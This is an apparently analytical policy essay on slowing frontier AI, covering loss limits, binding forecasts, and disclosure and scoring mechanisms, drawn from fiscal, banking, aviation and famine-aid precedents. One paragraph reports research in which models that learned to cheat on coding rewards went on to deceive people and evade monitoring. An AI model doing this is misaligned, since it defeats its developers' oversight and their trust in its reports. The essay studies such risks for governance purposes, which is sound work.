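Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to the proposal was that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. Companies use this stage to teach models to write code, solve scientific problems and work as agents.

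The figures he used, as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of the progress in between.

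*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that a loss limit would also lead developers to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to collect them without doing what its developers intended. In research that Anthropic published in November 2025, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations they had never trained on. If companies did rely more on this kind of training, their models might be less capable than they would have been without the limit, but harder to trust.

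Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would still allow, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other kinds of training. Halving the speed would still slow progress much more than any company has by pausing alone.

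### Measuring loss honestly

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.8. The model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second model. Anthropic therefore had an interest in opposing a version of OpenAI's limit that didn't adjust for this difference. But its objection about reinforcement learning rests on OpenAI's own figures, and Pachocki had raised the same problem.

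Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove most of this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily put together a shared set of text for testing every company's models. They are more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be −ln 0, which is infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Anyone would notice that trick, but a subtler one, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, might leave it unclear whether the company was cheating or had found a better method.

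They also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped companies from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on better pretraining methods too. They suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would come too late to prevent the danger that worries them most.

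They still support Pachocki's proposal because it would gain some time, and companies that had agreed on one limit could add others. They would want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies were complying, which Pachocki did not include.

According to 极客慢生活, Kaplan wants any limit to consider several measures, including how capable a model is once all its training is done and how inclined it is to evade monitoring. These relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but are harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, and METR is already struggling to write tasks that are hard enough.

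## Designs that make a precise forecast binding

Pachocki's loss limit has no independent judge. A rule that people cannot easily escape needs one, and three other components as well:

1. an event that people define in advance, such as "the chance that AI will automate AI research within a year is above 15%"
2. a judge who does not bear the cost of finding that the event has happened
3. a consequence that follows without a new decision
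4. an escape clause that is costly to use, so that people save it for emergencies

Governments and companies have tried all of these outside AI safety, though rarely all at once.

### Chile's copper panel

Chile ties government spending to a forecast of the copper price. It is the world's largest copper exporter, so public income rises when the price is high. Since 2001 its governments have set targets for the "structural balance", which is the surplus or deficit the budget would have if the economy were on its long-run trend and copper were selling at its expected average price for the next ten years. When copper sells for more than that, the government is supposed to save the extra income. A minister who would rather spend it has a reason to claim that the high price will last, so a panel of outside experts forecasts the price. Another panel estimates trend output.

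Dipres' *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026), the minutes of the latest copper panel, shows how Chile's budget office turns expert forecasts into a reference price. Each of 24 experts forecast the price for every year from 2027 to 2036. The office averaged each expert's ten figures, dropped the highest and lowest averages, and took the mean of the other 22, which was 537 US cents a pound. It published every forecast and the reasoning behind it, but did not identify which expert made each forecast.

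Dropping the extremes makes it hard for one person to manipulate the result. The expert with the lowest forecast predicted an average of 415 cents. If that expert had named an absurdly high price instead, the office would have dropped it, and the panel's figure would have risen by only about 8 cents. A slightly higher forecast copper price also allows only slightly more spending, so there is less to gain from a small distortion than under the American deficit law of 1985, which had a sharp threshold.

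The budget office still chooses whom to invite, and if it invited 24 optimists, dropping two forecasts would not help much. In 2025 the office stopped consulting Cochilco, the state copper commission, to reduce possible bias, according to Plusmining (2025), a consultancy with a member on the panel.

The panel faced its hardest test in the copper boom of 2003 to 2008. *Una solución a la prociclicidad fiscal* (Frankel, 2011) recounts that politicians pressed the government to treat the high price as permanent. The panel judged it mostly temporary, and the government saved most of the windfall, running a surplus of almost 9% of GDP at the peak. In June 2008 President Michelle Bachelet was unpopular, partly for refusing to spend the money. A year later the price had fallen, the government was using its savings to soften a recession, and her approval was the highest of any president since Chile's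 return to democracy. The government still spent more in 2009 than the rule allowed.

Independent experts can also be wrong. One member of the 2026 panel put the average copper price since 1960 at about 370 cents, so the panel expects prices over the next decade to be about 45% above that average. Several members expect electric grids and data centres to keep demand high. But Frankel found that copper prices tend to return to their long-run average and that people are slow to notice this. If the panel is making that mistake, Chile will overspend even though the forecast is honest.

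### Where the optimism went

One objection to binding rules is that they recreate the incentive to distort forecasts, as deficit limits did for euro-area budget forecasts. Frankel (2011), in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, thought Chile had solved this problem. Official budget forecasts in a sample of 33 countries were too optimistic on average, but Chile's were not, and he credited the panels.

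Chile's later record is worse. Torres (2026), a Chilean policy researcher, compared the government's targets with the results:

| Year | Target for structural balance (% of GDP) | Result | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −3.9 | +0.5 | 4.4 better |
| 2023 | −2.1 | −2.7 | 0.6 worse |
| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.3 | 1.4 worse |
| 2025 | −1.1, later changed to −1.6 | −3.7 | 2.1 worse than the later target |

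The panels forecast only copper prices and trend output, while the finance ministry forecasts its own tax revenue. Torres blames the misses partly on systematic overestimates of that revenue. In 2024 the government collected $4.3 billion less than it had budgeted for, according to *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025) by Chile's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo. Most of the gap came from ordinary taxes. The ministry had also expected a law against tax evasion to bring in 0.73% of GDP in 2026, but later cut that figure to 0.12%. The council checks how the ministry calculates the structural balance but does not review its methods for forecasting revenue, according to a footnote in the council's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026).

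This fits the objection, since the optimism was in the part of the forecast that no outsider made. It does not prove that anyone distorted the numbers on purpose. A fall in lithium prices caused some of the 2024 shortfall, and the ministry may have had poor models, though a government that wanted to spend more had little reason to improve them.

Governments have also changed the target. They missed their original targets in 13 of the rule's first 23 years, but only 8 times when measured against the targets as revised. In 2026 a new government replaced that year's target, a deficit of 1.1% of GDP, with one of 2.6%. It also changed how the structural balance is calculated, in a decree published in the Diario Oficial (2026), the official gazette. The new method cuts the projected deficit for 2026 from 3.7% to 2.8%, which is still above the new target. The fiscal council had recommended several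 of the changes because the old method made the structural balance look worse whenever the copper price rose.

An escape clause can restrain people only if breaking the rule outright has worse consequences for them than using the clause. Chile's government can use its escape clause only after an extraordinary, temporary event outside its control that does serious damage, such as a natural disaster. In practice it hardly needs the clause, because missing a target without it has such mild consequences. The ministry has to propose corrective measures, and the council then gives its opinion of them. After the 2025 miss, the ministry ordered about $1.4 billion of cuts but also recognised about $3.4 billion of extra spending, much of it legally unavoidable.

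### A forecaster the British government bypassed

Britain delegates more of the forecast than Chile does. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body created in 2010, makes the official forecasts of both the economy and the public finances. In September 2022, however, the government was still able to announce a budget without an OBR forecast.

On 23 September the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it for his plans, but he went ahead without an updated forecast. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job after 38 days, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned the following week.

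Investors would probably have disliked unfunded tax cuts even with a forecast, and the pension funds' own borrowing made the fall in bond prices worse. But investors knew that the OBR could have produced a forecast, so they had reason to suspect that the government did not want to see it. Disclosure theory predicts that investors in this situation will treat silence as bad news.

The UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* requires the Treasury to ask for a forecast before it announces any "fiscally significant" measure. It came into force on 15 October 2024, according to Ross Martin's *The Budget Responsibility Bill*. The UK government's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility text on the fiscal lock* (2024) set the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, which Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded. Costs and savings count separately, so a £40 billion tax cut needs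 a forecast even if a £40 billion spending cut offsets it. The Act also covers combinations of measures, so a chancellor cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a large measure into small ones and announcing them on different days.

If the Treasury skips the forecast anyway, the OBR must tell a parliamentary committee and prepare its own costing as soon as it reasonably can. The OBR can't stop the measure, so the consequence is embarrassment, which will deter a government only if investors or voters care about the missing forecast, as they did in 2022.

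The escape clause is better than Chile's. It covers measures that respond to an emergency and are meant to end within two years. The Treasury has to explain why there is an emergency, and the OBR can prepare a report anyway if it reasonably disagrees. Kwarteng's permanent tax cuts would not have qualified, but the two-year energy bill subsidy the government announced the same month probably would have. The Treasury could still loosen the rule, since it writes the Charter that contains the threshold. But it has to publish a draft of the change at least 28 days before putting it to Parliament, so it cannot loosen the rule on the day of a budget.

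An AI law could give an assessor the power to report without an invitation, as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility can. If a company released a model without a required assessment, the assessor would have to publish one.

### Bank regulators who had to act

American bank regulators in the 1980s often knew that a savings bank was insolvent and let it stay open, hoping it would recover. Closing it would have meant admitting a failure under their supervision. Many of these banks took bigger risks and lost more, at taxpayers' expense. In 1991 Congress took away much of the regulators' freedom to keep insolvent banks open.

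Under the 1991 law, regulators sort banks by their capital, the amount by which their assets exceed their debts. A bank that falls below the required level has to limit its growth, stop paying dividends and submit a plan to raise more capital. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over or document why another course would work better. If a bank's failure causes the deposit insurance fund a large loss, an inspector general investigates how the regulators supervised it, so officials who delay know they will be asked about it.

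In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund in the financial crisis. The rules imposed a strong consequence but triggered it too late, because capital tended to fall only after other signs of trouble had appeared.

Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of capital, and borrowers will never repay $10 of the loans. The bank is $2 short of paying its debts, but it can report $8 of capital until it admits that the loans are bad. Most of the evidence comes from the bank's own accounts, so the bank can delay the consequence it will suffer. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as "well capitalized", the highest category, when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, and it failed the next day.

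A rule for AI could fail in the same way if it relied on a developer's own tests or forecasts.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once tied billions of dollars to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to its "pre-AGI" technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording through several versions:

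| Date | Event | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the new technology |
| 2023, as The Information reported | AI able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | An independent expert panel | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which also loses its rights to OpenAI's research methods |
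| April 2026 | None | None | Revenue sharing runs through 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, at Microsoft's expense. Defining AGI by profit made its arrival easier to measure, but profit had little to do with what the AI could do. A system might be extremely dangerous and earn nothing, or it might earn $100 billion from advertising without being especially capable.

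The independent panel solved the problem of who would judge whether AGI had arrived, but the companies also reduced what depended on its verdict. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if AGI arrived first, and that its rights to research methods would end by 2030 in any case. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

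The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through rival cloud providers. Still, they had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI carefully, and they ended up preferring a calendar date, which nobody can dispute. A date works for dividing revenue but less well for safety, because a dangerous model may arrive years before or after it.

The clause also gave OpenAI an incentive to say that its AI was very capable. Its safety policy creates the opposite incentive, because OpenAI saves money by finding that a model is below a threshold. A judge who knew about only the contract or only the policy could have misread OpenAI's motives.

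### What American AI rules contain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February, by revising its framework and publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

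The law defines a frontier model precisely, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The law's duties for each new frontier model may therefore not apply to some of the most capable models.

Reuters reported that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

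Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the arrangements already in place:

| Rule | Event | Judge | Consequence | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Thresholds each company sets | The company, with the state enforcing | A penalty for breaking its own framework | Revise the framework and publish the reasons |
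| White House accord | None, only deadlines | Auditors the companies hire | None in law | Withdraw |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Federal regulator | The government may block a model | The government can decline to act |
| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | Federal regulator | No release without approval | The regulator can approve the model anyway |
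| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, if the government sets them | Government evaluators inside companies | The government may block a model, and developers are liable for some harms | The government can decline to act |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to imposing a consequence without a new decision, because the company has to wait if the regulator does nothing. If the regulator only had the power to block, officials would have to decide to confront a company, possibly over the objections of the White House and investors. The SAFE AI Act has the best-placed judge, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

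Support for an outside judge is growing within the industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before anyone releases the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes how METR and three other organisations evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such assessors can be good judges, but a law or contract still has to specify what happens when they find a problem.

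None of these American rules is triggered by a forecast, and none has companies report when they expect to cross a threshold, which the EU's code of practice does. A legislature could copy Chile's panel and have each member estimate the chance that AI will automate AI research within a year. If the average were above 15%, companies would need approval for larger training runs.

This panel's forecasts would be harder to check than those of Chile's panel. Chile's budget barely affects the world price of copper, so anyone can later compare the forecast with the price. A restriction on AI training would change what the panel was forecasting. The panel would have to estimate what would happen without the restriction, and nobody could check that estimate once the restriction took effect, so companies could call every restriction a false alarm.

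### When two companies would slow down by themselves

Companies might not need a law if each were willing to slow down as long as its rivals did. OpenAI's leaders seem to hope for such an arrangement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

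Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would keep to such an agreement without a government. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

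Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety research. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster than if both pace, by

(1 − g)(α − β).

When the risk of disaster is lower than this, racing pays better, and an agreement to pace will not last. A firm gives up more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless, because it also loses ground. The cost is then

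(1 − g)α,

and the firm will slow down only if the risk is higher than that.

In an invented example, safety advances at half of full speed, α is 60% a year and β is 40%. For simplicity, the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety.

| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Race |
| 10% to 30% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
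| Above 30% | Pace, because even a firm facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while |

At a risk of 20%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can make this happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing throughout. A one-sided promise to pause is therefore useful in this range only if it persuades the rival to pause too. A conditional promise, like most of those Anthropic now makes, could achieve the same with less to lose. If the risk is below 10%, it isn't in the firm's interest to keep either kind of promise.

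The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so at a risk of 5% a year they would race, even though the public might lose far more than they do. This is the strongest case for a law, because a voluntary agreement would fail when the public most needed it.

A forecast could also help here without legal force. If both firms read "could cause a disaster" as a 5% risk, they will race. If a forecast convinces them that the risk is 20%, they could agree to pace themselves, although they might still fail to reach an agreement.

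The agreement holds because each firm threatens to race if the other cheats. The threat needs no judge to enforce it, but carrying it out brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat also works only if each firm can find out what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's AI only on release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead in secret. In the invented example, if the firms discount future profits at 25% a year and the risk is 12%, pacing can last only if cheating is discovered within about eight months. At a risk of 20%, discovery can take more than three and a half years. Below 10%, pacing cannot last however open the firms are.

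Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But their model has only two companies, which agree about the risk. A third company that put the risk at 5% would want to race no matter what the evaluators reported, and the other two would have much less reason to hold back.

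## Designs that make a precise forecast welcome

Two AI companies are unlikely to agree to slow down if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, so it would help if both said what they expect. A rule that binds companies to act on their own forecasts may discourage this, because it gives them a reason to skew their forecasts or not make any. Another approach is to change what forecasters gain or lose by being precise, which people have tried with money, anonymity, legal protection and long-run scoring, mostly outside AI.

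### Money that follows a forecast

Clear warnings achieved little in Somalia in 2011. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a UN food security unit had warned of a growing crisis since August 2010. In March 2011 the network said that famine was possible if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, but donors gave little until the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July. Money then arrived quickly. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died between October 2010 and April 2012, many of them before the declaration.

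Under the UN's definition, a famine exists only when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. Like the death counts that triggered the World Bank's pandemic bonds, these figures are hard to manipulate, but they reach their thresholds too late to prevent many deaths.

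Rob Bailey of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2013 that donor governments had political reasons to wait. A minister who pays early may seem to have wasted the money if no famine follows, and gets little credit if the money prevents one. Donors also had practical reasons to wait. The armed group al-Shabaab had banned many aid agencies from the areas it controlled, and American counterterrorism rules made agencies afraid of accidentally helping the group. The United States eased those rules only after the famine declaration.

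Forecast-based finance lets donors make the decision before there is a crisis to argue about. Aid agencies usually set it up like this:

1. They study past disasters to find a forecast that is early and reliable enough to act on.
2. They choose a trigger, such as a 50% chance of a flood as large as those that come once in five years.
3. They write down what they will do, who will do it and what it will cost.
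4. A donor sets the money aside and releases it when the forecast reaches the trigger, without a new appeal.

In 2020, the UN's emergency fund tied aid for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh to forecasts. A forecast one to two weeks ahead was the signal for agencies to get ready, and a second forecast, up to five days ahead, released the money. The second trigger was met on 4 July, and the fund paid out about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 each to some 23,000 households.

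The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that the programme was supposed to pay but couldn't, for practical reasons. The households that received money were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and were still eating somewhat better three months later. The researchers did not assign the payments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was also between some money and none, so it is weaker evidence on whether paying before a flood is better than paying soon after it.

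The people who forecast the river had little reason to be vague, because a high forecast helped flood victims and a false alarm did little harm. Suppose a payment costs 20 units and prevents 50 units of harm if there is a flood. Under the cost-loss rule, the payment is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 40%. But a poor family can also use the cash in a dry year. If the family gains 10 units from the money whether or not there is a flood, the net cost is 10 units and the cut-off falls to 20%.

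A government could do something similar for AI. It could set aside money to protect hospitals and power grids from hacking, and release it when a panel put the chance of some dangerous capability above 15%. AI companies would lose nothing by giving the panel honest figures. The security firms that would receive the money should not be on the panel, because they would gain by exaggerating the risk. The trigger would be less reliable than the one in Bangladesh, where forecasters could test their methods on decades of floods.

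A fixed trigger will miss some disasters. A scheme tied to one river pays nothing when another floods, however accurate the forecast. Likewise, a fund tied to AI-assisted hacking would pay nothing for AI-assisted biological threats.

### Dates for a regulator

The European Union already asks AI companies for dated forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

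The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has developers sort each major risk into tiers. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The code makes this less risky for companies in two ways. Companies send their full safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the Office has to protect confidential business information, so rivals need not see when a company expects to reach a tier. Under the code, information about future developments also "will be understood as subject to change", so a company that expects to reach a tier in 2028 has not promised to do so.

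The code doesn't require much precision. An estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a company could write "2027 to 2035" without saying how likely any year was. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, has spaces for a better answer. This would include the probability of exceeding the current tier within a given number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the forecast. An official with a 15% cut-off could use such an answer immediately.

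Companies also define the tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, has three tiers each for hacking, loss of control, and weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no usable tiers for it. The measure calls for dates only where a company has defined tiers, so OpenAI may not have to give one for manipulation.

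Its top tier for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That closely matches the "Critical" rating that OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra under its own safety policy. If the model has reached the top tier, OpenAI has no higher tier to forecast. Under METR's template, a company should always define at least one tier beyond its current abilities, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

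The public summary gives no estimate of when OpenAI will reach any tier. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a precise date or a very wide range in the unpublished version. Outsiders can't tell, so they can't judge whether confidentiality has made the company more precise.

### Pooling the companies' forecasts

In March 2026 the Commission discussed this measure with the companies that had signed the code. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission was considering industry-wide forecasts that would combine anonymous contributions from the companies with trends in computing capacity, algorithms and data. Companies had questions about how this would affect their compliance, and the code's wording resolves only some of them. A company may take pooled forecasts into account and help produce them, but it still has to estimate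 when its own models will reach the next tier.

The group met again on 17 July and discussed how to monitor models after release and when a company may change its safeguards because of a less careful rival, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The account describes no further work on pooled forecasts, so that work may have stalled or be continuing privately.

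Pooling would help a company that wants to warn the public but fears the headlines. It would also bring together information that no outside forecaster has. But an average can hide the most important answer. Suppose five companies estimate the chance that they will reach some dangerous tier within a year:

| | Company A | Companies B to E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 30% | 30% each | 30% |
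| One company is far ahead | 90% | 15% each | 30% |

A regulator would urgently want to know about the second case, especially which company was at 90%. Publishing all five numbers without names would reveal the gap, but with so few companies, people in the industry could probably guess who was ahead. The Fed's anonymous interest rate projections come from 19 officials, and people still try to work out whose is whose.

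Anonymity also removes some of the reason to be honest. A company that gave a falsely reassuring number would not be embarrassed when the number proved wrong. The regulator could fix this by recording which company gave each forecast, scoring each company privately and publishing only the combined forecast.

Companies may hesitate to give the AI Office such a record, because the Office can now use what it learns against them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company that had privately forecast such an incident might have to explain why it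 did not prevent the incident.

The AI Office still has good reason to ask hard questions. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the law's most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, which is easier for test results than for forecasts.

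### Protecting people who disclose a problem

American companies faced a similar problem before 2000, when many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. A company risked a lawsuit if it said its systems were ready and they then failed, but admitting they were not ready might supply evidence against it. Many companies therefore said as little as they could, even though their customers and suppliers needed to know whether the systems would work.

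Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998. The act made it much harder to sue a company over an inaccurate statement about its readiness unless the company had known the statement was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. Opponents in court generally could not use a statement labelled as a readiness disclosure to prove that the company's systems were faulty. Competitors could also share information about the problem with less fear of antitrust law. But the act did not excuse companies if their products failed.

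Companies disclosed more over the following year, and the president's council on the problem later praised the act for encouraging them to share information. Its effect is hard to isolate because the Securities and Exchange Commission had already told public companies in August 1998 to describe their readiness, costs and backup plans, and the approaching deadline also made customers more insistent. The act did not protect statements in documents filed with the commission from securities lawsuits, so it does little to explain why companies disclosed more in their annual reports.

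An AI law could extend the same principle beyond the business forecasts that the securities safe harbour protects. If a company wrote that there was a 10% chance of a disaster by 2028, a court could refuse to treat the forecast as proof that the company had foreseen the harm. The company would still have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Confidential aviation reporting has lasted much longer. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and flew into a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

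The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised leniency. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme the following year. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

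NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and many thousands a month more recently. Some of this growth came from heavier air traffic, online forms and airlines that pass on reports from their own schemes, so the totals can't show how much the promise of leniency increased reporting. They also can't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report. Still, pilots have kept using the scheme for half a century, and they probably wouldn't have if they thought NASA would betray them.

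The EU's AI Office both collects the forecasts and enforces the rules, which puts it in the position the FAA was originally in. Samwald and colleagues wrote that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the measure on timelines includes no such statement. A separate body with no power to punish might get franker forecasts if companies trusted it not to pass on their names.

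Protecting those who report problems can also shelter negligence. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It used a voluntary disclosure programme, separate from NASA's, that usually spares airlines a fine. An FAA supervisor accepted the report and let the planes keep flying for several days, although the programme required that the airline had already stopped the violation. Inspectors later found cracks in some of the planes. The FAA did not propose a fine until 2008, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress. It proposed $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

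The programme's rules were sensible, but the supervisor did not apply them. An AI company could abuse similar protection by forecasting a danger, doing nothing about it and then pointing to its candour. The protection should therefore end if the company doesn't act on its forecast, and someone other than its usual supervisor should check whether it has acted.

### Judging forecasters on a long record

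People who are confident that they will get a fair hearing need less legal protection. Tetlock and Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, think intelligence analysts rarely get one. Their paper *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* describes "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame an agency for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm. US agencies faced the first complaint after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the second after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

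An agency can respond to each complaint by warning more often after a miss, which leads to more false alarms, and less often after a false alarm, which leads to more misses. Neither change makes it better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers argue that analysts in this position sensibly protect themselves with vague wording, and that agencies avoid keeping clear records of their accuracy.

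Their remedy is to judge analysts on many forecasts using probability scores, such as the Brier score, which averages squared errors. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q. The score they can expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for reporting dishonestly, and it is zero only when q = p. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

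In this example, three analysts each forecast ten events that all have a 30% chance of happening, and three of the events happen:

| Analyst | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average over ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Honest | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Alarmist | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The honest analyst is never the best on a single event. An inquiry into a disaster would praise the alarmist, and a review after a quiet year would praise the reassuring analyst. The honest analyst does best only over the whole set of events, and ten may be too few to show it. If the events are independent, the reassuring analyst will look better than the honest one 70% of the time after one event, 15% after ten and 2% after fifty.

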